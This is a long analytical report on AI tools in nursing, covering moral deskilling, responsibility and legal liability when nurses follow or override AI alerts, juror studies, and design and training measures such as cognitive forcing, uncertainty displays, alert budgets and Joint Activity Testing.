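Suppose a patient agrees to an operation while looking at his son the whole time. An experienced nurse might wonder whose decision it is, and ask the son to fetch a coffee so that she can talk to the patient alone. She probably learned this by sitting through many such conversations. If software conducts them instead and reports only "patient consents", she doesn't see the patient looking at his son and can't learn from the conversation.

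In *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about AI that selects which of a patient's words are worth recording. An automatic note might record that a woman's pain is four out of ten and leave out her remark that she doesn't want to be a nuisance. The nurse who heard the remark can still act on it, but a nurse who takes over at 7 a.m. and reads only the note won't know about it.

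*Deskilling dilemma* makes the same case about clinicians in general, warning that those who rely too heavily on AI may be less prepared to recognise when its suggestions conflict with a patient's interests or values. This is a plausible prediction, but nobody has shown a loss of moral skill comparable to the loss of visual skill in the colonoscopy study. Such a loss would be hard to measure, because experts agree less readily on the right answer to an ethical question than on whether a scan shows a growth.

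Nurses also get moral practice from much of their work that AI hardly affects, such as deciding how to answer a frightened patient or whether to challenge a doctor. Vallor thought technology could improve moral skills as well as weaken them, but that market and cultural forces at the time were not pushing it to improve them. Hospital software could, for example, prompt a nurse to ask what a patient wants before it displays a recommendation. Hospitals might not buy such software, though, because it would slow nurses' work.

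### Does AI bring nurses closer to patients?

The theoretical argument is based on the assumption that AI distances nurses from patients, but companies that sell AI usually promise that it will give nurses more time at the bedside.

Figures on time saved don't show whether AI gives nurses more time with patients. If a tool cuts the time for end-of-shift notes by 83%, as McKinsey reported of Mercy Health, a nurse who used to spend half an hour on them saves about 25 minutes. She could spend those minutes with patients, but she might need them to check the drafts, or the hospital might assign her another patient. Someone would have to record where nurses were and what they were doing, before and after the tool was introduced, to show that they spent more time with patients.

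Alanazi and colleagues surveyed Egyptian intensive care nurses about care that patients did not receive. The survey covered 38 nursing activities, some of which concerned patients' sense of belonging and self-esteem. On a scale from 1 (never missed) to 5 (always missed), the average was about 2.1. Scores did not differ significantly between nurses who had received training or support in using AI and those who hadn't.

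All the nurses in the survey had used AI-related tools, so they couldn't be compared with nurses who hadn't. In the interviews, nurses said the tools could help with workflow and communication, but some worried about the tools' effect on empathy. The same questionnaire would be more informative if a hospital gave it to nurses before and after introducing an AI system.

Monitoring systems could bring a nurse to a patient's bedside more or less often, depending on what they show. At the Kaiser hospital in Modesto, bedside staff have to evaluate every alert, so even a false one brings a nurse to the patient. A patient with no alert may get fewer visits than before. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the system would direct nurses to 114 and give them a reason to pass by the other 886. Nurses might spend the same total time at the bedside, but less of it with quiet patients who are lonely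 or frightened but not deteriorating.

Closeness depends on attention as well as time. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that clinicians may become so preoccupied with interpreting AI output that they engage less with the patient. A nurse can spend ten minutes at the bedside looking at a screen. Paper charts and ordinary computers cause the same problem, so AI is to blame only if it makes the problem worse. Ambient documentation could help, because a nurse who doesn't have to type can look at the patient.

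Which tasks a hospital gives to AI may matter as much as how many. One common proposal is to treat AI as a partner, not a substitute, and to give each task to whichever of the two, nurse or AI, does it better. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing* (2021) broadly accepts the idea of partnership but objects to dividing the work this way, because efficiency could overshadow caring. For example, an AI telephone agent might take a medical history faster and more completely than a nurse. But a nurse who takes the history herself may also learn that the patient is terrified of anaesthetics, and he may trust her more when she later prepares him for surgery.

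### An experiment to separate overtrust from disengagement

An experiment could test much of this with written cases. Nurses would first assess each patient on their own. Three groups would then receive identically worded advice that no further check is needed, and in some cases the advice would be wrong. One group would believe the advice came from an AI system, another from a senior colleague and the third from a written protocol. A fourth group would get no advice.

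After receiving the advice, each nurse would rate the patient's risk again and decide whether to check on him. She would then learn that one of the patients she had decided not to check on had collapsed. She would rate her own responsibility for the collapse and say how far she would excuse another nurse who had done the same.

The second risk rating is essential because it shows what the nurse believed when she made her decision. The explanations predict different combinations of answers from nurses who followed the wrong advice.

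| | Her view of the patient after the advice | Her responsibility for the harm | Her view of another nurse who did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | He is safe | About what she would feel after her own mistake | An honest mistake |
| Moral disengagement | He may be in danger | Low, because of the advice | Excusable, because of the advice |
| Moral distress | He may be in danger | Uncertain, but she feels bad about it | Wrong, even if the nurse felt she had no choice |

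Comparing the groups would then show whether AI affects disengagement differently from other sources of guidance. If nurses disengage more with AI advice than with no advice, but equally with AI, a protocol or a senior colleague, then AI is one more authority to which they can shift responsibility. If they disengage most with AI, that would support the argument from theory. If they take more responsibility after AI advice than after a colleague's, as the imaginary bank employees did, that would weaken it.

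In the bank experiments, differences in how responsible people felt ranged from about a quarter to half a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups, the nursing experiment would need about 130 nurses in each of its four groups, or 520 in all. For a difference of 0.24, it would need nearly 1,100.

The hardest part of such a study would be getting honest answers, because nurses know what a good nurse is supposed to say and lose nothing by accepting blame for an imaginary collapse. One remedy would be to give them a real reason not to check. For example, they could open the patient's full chart before deciding, but reading it would take five minutes of their own time. A nurse who rates the patient as in danger, leaves the chart closed and then blames the AI would be showing moral disengagement on a small scale.

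## Who answers for harm when a nurse follows or overrides the AI?

A nurse may feel more or less responsible for a patient's collapse than she is. When a patient suffers because a nurse followed wrong AI advice or rejected right advice, someone has to explain what happened and may owe compensation or lose a licence. That could be the nurse, a colleague, the hospital or the software's maker, and some philosophers would add the software itself.

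### Can an AI system be a moral agent?

In an essay in the bioethics journal Hastings Center Report, Ulrich and colleagues define a moral agent as a person who can tell right from wrong and has to answer for their actions. They cite a US association of nursing colleges, which divides moral agency into noticing an ethical issue, choosing what to do and acting on that choice. A sepsis model calculates a risk without noticing ethical issues, and would calculate it the same way if the numbers didn't describe a patient.

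Ulrich and colleagues conclude that AI systems are not moral agents, mainly because they aren't sentient and have no sense of responsibility when harm occurs. Responsibility for using AI in a clinic therefore "lies squarely with the human actor", who in their essay is the nurse.

Even if the software can't be responsible, it doesn't follow that the nurse alone is. Everyone who had a part in the harm could still be responsible, including the people who designed the alert, bought it and wrote the protocol for it. Ulrich and colleagues seem partly aware of this, since they also say hospitals should never use AI in nursing care unless the nurse knows about it and understands it.

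Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, defend a concept of moral agency that doesn't require free will or mental states. An agent must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its state without outside prompting and change the rules it follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they compare such agents to search-and-rescue dogs. A dog that saves someone is the source of a good act, and its owner can correct it when it behaves badly, but nobody considers it morally responsible. Software could likewise be accountable without being responsible, and people could modify or delete it if it caused harm.

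A sepsis model that stays fixed between updates might not qualify even on this view, because it doesn't change its own rules. Ulrich and colleagues object that the distinction seems to eliminate accountability by definition. The philosopher Deborah Johnson objects on more practical grounds that treating software as a moral agent draws attention away from the people who made it and chose to use it. Hospitals can already deal with a faulty system before anyone has worked out which human was at fault, which Floridi and Sanders see as an advantage of their approach. UC Davis, for example, stopped using the BioButton sensor without having to decide whether it was a moral agent.

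Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, proposes that people could sometimes treat AI systems as if they were responsible, while accepting that full responsibility belongs to humans. According to Ulrich and colleagues, the proposal would also let people demand that a system's programmers or users take responsibility for behaviour they could neither control nor foresee. That might comfort an injured patient's family, but the demand could fall on the nurse, who is one of the users. Tigard also thinks that practitioners should often take the blame for medical errors, and even for unavoidable harm. It is generous of a nurse to apologise for something she couldn't prevent, but a hospital that assigns her the blame may be avoiding its own responsibility.

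The dispute matters to a nurse mainly because it affects how much blame she bears. A sepsis model can't apologise to a family, pay compensation or lose a licence, so if an inquiry assigned it part of the blame, nobody would answer for that share.

### The responsibility gap

Most philosophers accept at least three conditions for holding someone responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The person must have had some control over the outcome, been able to know that harm might follow, and been free to act differently.

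Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for harm caused by a machine that learns. With an ordinary product, the maker passes control to the user through the instructions. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. When a machine changes its own rules during use, neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to deserve the blame if it causes harm.

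One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this led to more false diagnoses in healthy people. A patient who is wrongly told she has cancer may suffer badly, although the programmers did their best. An expert could check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismisses this solution in a footnote. He argues that the software was meant for places without experts, and that it would be unnecessary if an expert could be assigned to every machine.

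Hospitals have largely adopted the solution Matthias dismissed, with the nurse as the expert. This closes the responsibility gap only if she can catch the AI's errors. In the Ohio State experiment, participants apparently couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. A nurse in that position can reject the AI's advice but has no good way of knowing when she should.

The gap is also narrower for software that doesn't keep learning on the ward. A hospital that has tested a sepsis model knows roughly how often it will be wrong, even though nobody can predict which patients it will be wrong about. The people who decide to use it anyway can explain that decision, which is often defensible. Matthias partly allows for this when he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*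 (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, goes further and argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap.

When current nursing software is involved in harm, the more common difficulty is probably that many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford encyclopedia's main example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and overconfidence in the software. One operator testified that she had become used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Like a nurse with alert fatigue, she tended to ignore them, and so didn't notice when the machine was about to give an overdose.

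### The moral crumple zone

A nurse working with AI can easily end up with most of the blame for harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and so protect the technology's reputation instead.

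One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room operators had no direct reading of the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had also ignored filters that kept causing trouble. Newspapers reported that human error had caused the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made it worse, but she objects to accounts that blamed only them.

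The same accident can raise both Matthias's worry, that nobody deserves the blame, and Elish's, that someone will be blamed anyway. When responsibility is hard to trace, people are tempted to blame the person whose name is in the record.

### A wrong alert and a right one

If Adam Hart had given in and started the fluids, and the woman's lungs had filled, he would have been partly responsible. He had seen the dialysis catheter and predicted this harm, and he could have refused, as he actually did. The charge nurse who insisted on the fluids would have shared responsibility, as would whoever wrote the protocol, which apparently made no exception for kidney failure.

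Now suppose that a blanket had covered the catheter and the record didn't mention the patient's kidneys. A nurse who followed the protocol could fairly say that she didn't know. A proper examination would have revealed the catheter, but whether she should have found it depends on how much time she had. If the hospital had told staff to start fluids within minutes of a flag, blaming her alone for not looking longer would make her a crumple zone.

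In the opposite case, the software flags a man recovering from surgery, and the nurse examines him, finds nothing wrong and overrides the alert. Six hours later he is in septic shock. If only 14% of alerts are true, as in the earlier example, she had good reason to expect a false one. Her decision was reasonable, despite the outcome, if she examined him carefully and planned to check him again soon. Had she dismissed the alert from the desk, she would have neglected to examine him, which was within her control.

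The electronic record might look the same either way, with a red alert, the nurse's name and the time she dismissed it. It probably wouldn't show the false alerts she had already answered that night or the committee meeting that set the alert threshold. An override therefore tends to leave a clearer trail to the nurse than compliance does. But she did have real control here, and calling every blamed nurse a crumple zone would excuse the careless ones too.

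One way to divide the responsibility is to ask what each party could have done differently.

| | What they control | If the nurse follows a wrong alert | If the nurse overrides a right alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Her examination, and whether she acts or objects | Did she ignore a danger she saw or should have seen? | Did she check the patient before dismissing it? |
| Charge nurse or physician | Orders, and the response to objections | Did they overrule a sound objection? | Did they help when she was unsure? |
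| Hospital | Thresholds, protocols, training and staffing | Did the protocol allow for exceptions? | Had false alerts made the true one hard to recognise? |
| Manufacturer | Design, testing and stated limits | Did it disclose which patients the software gets wrong? | Did the alert give her enough information to judge it? |

### Negligence, licences and employers

In the United States, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused an injury. For a nurse, the standard is roughly what a reasonably careful nurse would have done in the same circumstances. Nurses usually serve as the expert witnesses on that standard.

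A hospital protocol can be evidence of that standard, so a nurse who departs from one may have to explain why. But following it isn't a complete defence, because courts have long expected nurses to question orders that are plainly dangerous. Hart would have had a weak defence if he had given the fluids and cited the flag as his reason.

AI has so far changed little about who is legally liable for harm. US law holds physicians accountable for malpractice whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, and no federal statute assigns an AI system a share of the responsibility. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a patient harmed by a nurse's mistake will often sue the hospital, which also has more money than the nurse. The hospital may also be liable for its own failings, such as poor training.

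Suing the manufacturer is harder. A patient can often win a product liability case by proving that a product was defective, without showing that anyone was careless, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A manufacturer can also argue that its software only provided advice and that a licensed professional made the decision.

A state board of nursing can reprimand a nurse, or suspend or revoke her licence, for unsafe practice even if nobody sues. An employer can pay damages on her behalf, but a suspension still applies to her. Nurses therefore have reason to worry about blame even when they are unlikely to pay compensation themselves.

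In England, a patient would usually claim against the NHS trust that employed the nurse, and a judge would decide the case without a jury. A nurse is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what she did and that opinion is logically defensible. If some responsible nurses would have followed an alert and others would have dismissed it, both choices could be lawful. The Nursing and Midwifery Council decides separately whether a nurse is fit to practise.

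The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and monitoring after they go on sale. But Gitau (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act doesn't settle how humans and organisations should share responsibility for a joint decision. A separate EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of carelessness. It covers only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, so it won't help patients harmed by older ones.

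Gitau calls accountability for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis legally unresolved. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether a nurse was negligent because she followed, or overrode, an AI alert. The first such case will probably depend on expert evidence about what careful nurses do with alerts, and their practice may change as the software improves. Dismissing an alert that is wrong six times in seven is easier to defend than dismissing one that is nearly always right.

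### How lay jurors judge clinicians

Without rulings to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the decision harmed the patient.

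Participants judged physicians who accepted a standard recommendation more favourably than those who rejected one, according to Healthcare IT News. When the AI recommended nonstandard treatment, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care were no safer from liability than those who followed the advice. Legal scholars had predicted that following unusual AI advice would expose physicians to more lawsuits, but these results suggest otherwise. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarises the US evidence more strongly, stating that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable when they reject AI recommendations.

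Two studies looked at AI that finds something a radiologist misses. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) reports that in one, by Bernstein and colleagues, potential jurors considered a radiologist more liable for a missed diagnosis if AI had detected the abnormality. They considered the radiologist less liable if they also saw data on the AI's accuracy.

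In the other, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain that AI had flagged, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Mock jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice in an AI-assisted procedure rather than once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* presents this as evidence that perceived liability depends on how AI fits into a clinician's work.

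None of these experiments tested nurses. If jurors judged nurses as they judge physicians, a nurse who overrode a correct alert would risk being found liable, because the software had detected what she missed. Jurors might be more lenient if they learned that most of the software's alerts are false, or if she had examined the patient again before dismissing the alert. But they might be harsher on a nurse than on a physician because they expect her to follow instructions, or more lenient because they think she has less power.

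The experiments also leave out much of a real trial. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer says that liability also depends on expert testimony and on what happens among the jurors. Most disputes never reach a jury. Tacconelli and colleagues note that some legal systems leave the question to court-appointed experts, who may see AI differently than jurors do.

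### Accountability without authority

The American Nurses Association holds in its position statement on AI that nurses remain accountable for their practice when they use it. International nursing organisations also expect nurses to validate AI output and make sure decisions suit the patient, according to *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*. The case for this is strong because patients need someone who will answer to them, and the nurse is often the last person who can stop a wrong treatment.

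The main objection is that it is unfair to hold nurses accountable without giving them the necessary authority and information. A nurse can't validate a score if nobody has told her how often it is wrong, and she can't correct it if the software doesn't allow changes. Ulrich and colleagues report that the association's own code of ethics equates moral agency with freedom from constraints that could hinder ethical action. By that definition, a compulsory protocol reduces a nurse's moral agency, but she remains just as accountable.

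Automation can also move decisions away from the people who carry them out. The Stanford encyclopedia describes how public officials lost much of their discretion over benefits and fines to the managers and computer experts who turned the rules into software. Staffing software may do something similar to charge nurses. If it leaves a ward one nurse short and nobody on the ward can override it, the people who chose its settings should bear most of the responsibility for care missed during that shift.

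Unfair blame could harm patients as well as nurses, because a nurse who fears it may follow advice she thinks is wrong. Suppose she believes an AI recommendation has a 30% chance of being right, and that wrongly following it would harm the patient as much as wrongly overriding it. The patient is better off if she overrides it. But suppose also that, if the patient is harmed, she has an 80% chance of being blamed if she overrode the AI and a 20% chance if she followed it. Her overall chance of being blamed is then 24% if she overrides the AI and 14% if she follows it, so she has a reason to follow advice that is probably wrong.

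| | Chance of harm to the patient | Chance that the nurse gets blamed |
|---|---|---|
| She follows the recommendation | 70% | 0.7 × 20% = 14% |
| She overrides it | 30% | 0.3 × 80% = 24% |

To protect herself, the nurse would follow the AI's recommendation. With these invented figures, she would be safer following any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being right, but the patient needs her to override any with less than a 50% chance. The juror experiments suggest that a difference in this direction is plausible, but they don't show how large it is. Ulrich and colleagues worry about a related pressure, that nurses will get "dirty hands" by going along with AI that hospitals introduced without involving nurses.

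Removing accountability altogether would also be dangerous. A nurse who knew nobody would question her for following the AI would find it easier to displace responsibility onto it. She might also look less carefully, as the flight simulator experiment and Liu and Wu's study of shared responsibility suggest.

In the example, though, the problem comes from the difference between 80% and 20%. If the nurse were equally likely to be blamed for harm after either choice, the safer choice for her would also be the safer one for the patient. A hospital could move towards this by asking the same questions about harm whether she followed the AI or overrode it: what she knew, whether she examined the patient, and what she could have done. Ulrich and colleagues describe nurses as justifying decisions that differ from the AI's recommendations. If a hospital asks for reasons only when nurses disagree with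 the AI, agreeing will be less trouble for them.

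## Which designs and training keep nurses judging for themselves?

Agreeing with an AI system usually takes less effort than disagreeing with it. Designers have tried to offset this by slowing nurses down, showing them more about how uncertain its output is, and interrupting them less often. Educators have tried to teach nurses to question AI output. Researchers have tested few of these measures on working wards, so much of the evidence comes from physicians and members of the public.

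### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A nurse could record her own assessment before the software shows her its score, for example by marking that she is "not worried", "a little worried" or "very worried" about a patient. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which seeing the score first pulls her estimate towards it. Her rating also records what she thought at the time, which could help her if someone later asks why she overrode the AI.

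This is one form of cognitive forcing, meaning any step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before a diagnosis or have to consider an alternative before deciding.

The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 US adults looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some participants decided first and then saw the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation right away, and some had no AI.

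| Correct choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy that participants lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy was almost the same with and without forcing, so participants in the forcing groups probably did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%, estimated from the averages). Forcing could still be worthwhile on a ward, where a missed emergency matters more than a few small improvements. But people tended to find the most protective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

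Forcing has also failed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who didn't much enjoy effortful thinking. A nurse at the end of a night shift may be similarly reluctant to think hard, even if she isn't when rested.

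A nurse who writes down a first judgement may still defer to the AI without good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists classified mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. They sometimes changed a classification because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, but when only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Similarly, a nurse who marks "a little worried" and then relaxes on seeing a green icon would still have followed the procedure. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes this danger as handing over both the reasoning and the job of judging whether it is sound.

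Having nurses record a judgement before they see the AI's output also makes more sense for routine observations than for urgent alerts. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that in most experiments clinicians assess a case before seeing the AI's prediction, whereas many real tools send unprompted alerts. If a patient's oxygen is falling, the software should warn the nurse without waiting for her opinion. During routine observations, she is at the bedside anyway and can record her judgement in a few seconds with a tap on the screen.

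### Showing uncertainty and missing data

Showing nurses how uncertain a score is lets them decide how much weight to give it, but only if they understand the display. In the study by Rollwagen and colleagues, many participants misread staffing forecasts that came with 95% prediction intervals (ranges that should contain the true value 95 times in 100). The intervals also made participants less confident in their decisions, which can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but not when the lower confidence comes from misreading the chart.

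Simpler formats seem to work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when uncertainty was shown as a frequency. For an early warning score, that might read "about 14 in 100 patients with this score get worse". The traffic light and benchmark figure in the trial by Qazi and colleagues also improved physicians' reasoning. A nurse can read a frequency in seconds, but the hospital has to calculate it from its own patients and update it when the software or the ward changes.

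Uncertainty figures don't help much when a patient's problem isn't in the data. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend showing which data the software has, which data only people have, and which neither has. They argue that software can't reliably detect when its own model of the world is wrong, so a person has to detect it, and needs to see the underlying data next to the output to do so.

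Their example is a marathon runner whose resting heart rate is below a hospital's alarm threshold. The alarm keeps going off, but anyone who can see the runner's usual heart rate will realise the threshold doesn't suit this patient. A list of missing data would similarly help a nurse name something the system had not taken into account, which is a good reason to override it.

These recommendations are two of 14 design rules that Jalaeian and colleagues drew from a review of 120 articles. They revised the rules after 21 practitioners used them to evaluate technologies, and say the rules still need testing in practice.

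### When explanations help

Explanations meant to help a nurse notice bad advice can also make it more convincing. In the Ohio State experiment, marking the data most relevant to the patient did not protect participants from misleading predictions. *AI Watchdog* cites a set of five studies with 731 participants that suggests why. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

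If an alert gives "lactate 4.1 at 02:10" as its main reason, the nurse can open the result in a few seconds and see whether it is recent and belongs to the right patient. If the reason is "a pattern across 60 variables", she would have to reassess the patient from scratch to check it, so she will probably accept or ignore the alert without checking. Linking each sentence of an AI chart summary to the original entry would make the summary easy to check for errors, though it wouldn't reveal omissions.

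*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that even designs with cognitive forcing explain only the machine's own recommendation. An explanation of a sepsis alert lists the signs of sepsis, but it doesn't help a nurse who wonders whether the patient is bleeding. The paper proposes organising support around hypotheses instead. For this patient, the software might list which findings fit sepsis, which fit bleeding and which fit neither. That would take longer to read, perhaps a minute or two, so it would suit a puzzling case better than a routine round.

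Explanations can be useful even if they don't improve the nurse's own decision. Sivaraman et al. note that clinicians use them to justify decisions to colleagues. A nurse who has to wake a doctor at 3 a.m. can make a stronger case with "his breathing rate has gone from 18 to 26 in four hours" than with "his score is 64".

### Fewer and better-ranked alerts

Hospitals can also reduce alert fatigue by sending fewer alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a nursing review, covers 48 studies of alerts. The alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Staff in some hospitals had deliberately disabled the alarms.

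*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an "alert budget" before anyone trains the model. In its example, software scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day, making 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert, staff get six alerts a day, and if 20% of those are useful, about five are not. Staff might instead accept at most two alerts a day and require at least one in three to be useful. The software could then raise an alert on at most 1.7% of scores.

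The alert budget greatly reduces noise, but it may also remove useful warnings. Six alerts a day, of which 20% are useful, include 1.2 useful alerts, while two alerts a day, of which a third are useful, include only 0.67. Unless the lost alerts merely repeated earlier ones, staff would lose nearly half of the useful warnings.

The budget may also be unrealistic if serious deterioration is rare. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* reports 504 critical events in 60,251 patient-days of children's intensive care, or about one per 120 patient-days. At that rate, a full 20-bed unit would have one event about every six days, and two alerts a day would mean about 12 alerts per event. If each event had one useful alert, staff who wanted one alert in three to be useful could accept only about one alert every two days.

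*Simulation-Based Development, Stress Testing, and External Physiological Benchmarking* warns against using the number of false alerts to measure alert fatigue, which also depends on relevance, workload and how alerts fit into the work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that popped up when they opened a chart for another reason. One participant wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

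Other formats interrupt less. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes passive displays, which staff can consult when they choose but may overlook, and lists of high-risk patients. A ranked list helps a nurse decide whom to see first. However, it always puts someone at the top, even when nobody needs urgent care, and patients at the bottom may get less attention than they need.

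Some systems filter alarms automatically. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Education on Nursing Decision-Making in Intensive Care Units* gives the example of ignoring a brief drop in oxygen if the patient's circulation is stable. This could spare nurses a lot of noise, but it could also cause errors of omission, where nurses miss a problem because no alarm sounded. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical nuclear control room where AI filters out minor alarms and hides a slow fall in coolant pressure. A ward could reduce this risk by keeping the suppressed alarms in a list that nurses can open.

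### One deterioration alert, redesigned

Suppose a nurse opens a patient's chart at 2 a.m. to record a medicine. The patient is 68 and had bowel surgery two days ago. A red window appears that reads "HIGH RISK: 64", and she has to dismiss it or open a set of treatment orders before she can finish recording the medicine. She doesn't know what the 64 means or what it is based on.

Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they intervene, from showing data neutrally, through highlighting and recommending, to interrupting, blocking the user's work and taking over. They advise designers to use the least forceful option that works, because a misleading message does more damage when it is forceful. This window ranks high on their scale, and even a quiet AI score counts as moderately assertive because it offers a conclusion.

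In a redesigned version, the nurse takes the man's vital signs at 2 a.m. and marks "a little worried", because he is quieter than he was at midnight. The score then appears at the side of the screen, next to a graph of his breathing and heart rate over the past day. Below it are the lines "About 14 in 100 patients with this score get worse" and "No urine output recorded since 22:00". She checks his catheter bag, finds very little urine and calls the doctor.

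The display prompts the nurse to examine the patient and doesn't link to any treatment, because a risk score can't show whether he needs fluids. If she had been very worried, she could have called for help even with a low score. If the score had been high and she had not been worried, the software would have scheduled another check within the hour. If his vital signs had suddenly collapsed, it would have interrupted her at once, without waiting for a rating.

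The hospital would keep her first rating, her later decision and what happened to the patient. With enough cases, it could find out how often seeing the score led nurses to change a correct judgement to a wrong one, and how often it led them to correct a mistake. It could also check whether patients marked "very worried" were more likely to deteriorate than the rest. If they weren't, nurses would probably be entering the ratings without thinking.

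Some ideas in this design have more evidence behind them than others, and the combination needs testing. For example, the missing-data line might work just as well without the rating.

### Practice with planted errors

In an error drill, nurses would work through simulated patient cases with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and then review what they had missed. This would address the problem that a nurse may use a good system for months without seeing it fail.

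Researchers often plant errors to measure automation bias, as in the mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. But these experiments don't show whether practice with planted errors makes people better at catching them.

The closest evidence from nurses is Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, in which participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations even though they received feedback after every case. But they didn't learn how they could have spotted the errors, which would be the main point of a drill. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people running a simulated industrial process, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had experienced failures in training checked the automation's advice more thoroughly, but this might not be enough to stop people from following wrong advice.

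A useful drill would therefore concentrate on the ways the ward's own software fails, such as giving a low sepsis score in the first hour, before the patient has had a blood count. It would also need the right proportion of errors, because if half the advice is wrong, nurses may learn to reject a system that is right nine times in ten. At a realistic error rate of 10%, a nurse would need about 100 cases to meet ten errors, which would take 100 minutes at a minute each. A hospital could use a shorter drill with more errors if it told nurses that the real system is wrong less often.

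### Joint Activity Testing

Joint Activity Testing aims to show how a system affects nurses' decisions before a hospital buys or installs it, whereas drills aim to improve the nurses themselves. The testing method comes from the group behind the Ohio State experiment. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as evaluating people and machines together as the task gets harder, to anticipate how they will cope with untested situations.

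For a deterioration alert, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital decides what good performance means, for example high concern for patients who later had an emergency and low concern for the rest.
2. It collects past cases that range from easy to hard, and makes sure that the AI did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest.
3. Nurses judge the cases with and without the AI, and with each version of the display that the hospital is considering.
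4. The testers plot the nurses' performance against the difficulty of the cases. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs, and testers use them to look for points where performance collapses.
5. They report the results separately for good, moderate and bad AI performance.

An invented example shows why the last step matters.

| AI's performance | Cases | Nurses right without AI | Nurses right with AI |
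|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20 | 70% | 85% |
| Moderate | 6 | 70% | 70% |
| Bad | 4 | 70% | 30% |
| All cases | 30 | 70% | 75% |

If the hospital looked only at the average result, it would buy the system. The separate results show that nurses get most cases wrong when the AI performs badly, so the hospital might change the display first or restrict the alert to patients on whom it works well. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) presents testing people and AI together, and doing so across a full range of AI performance, as minimum requirements for safety-critical work.

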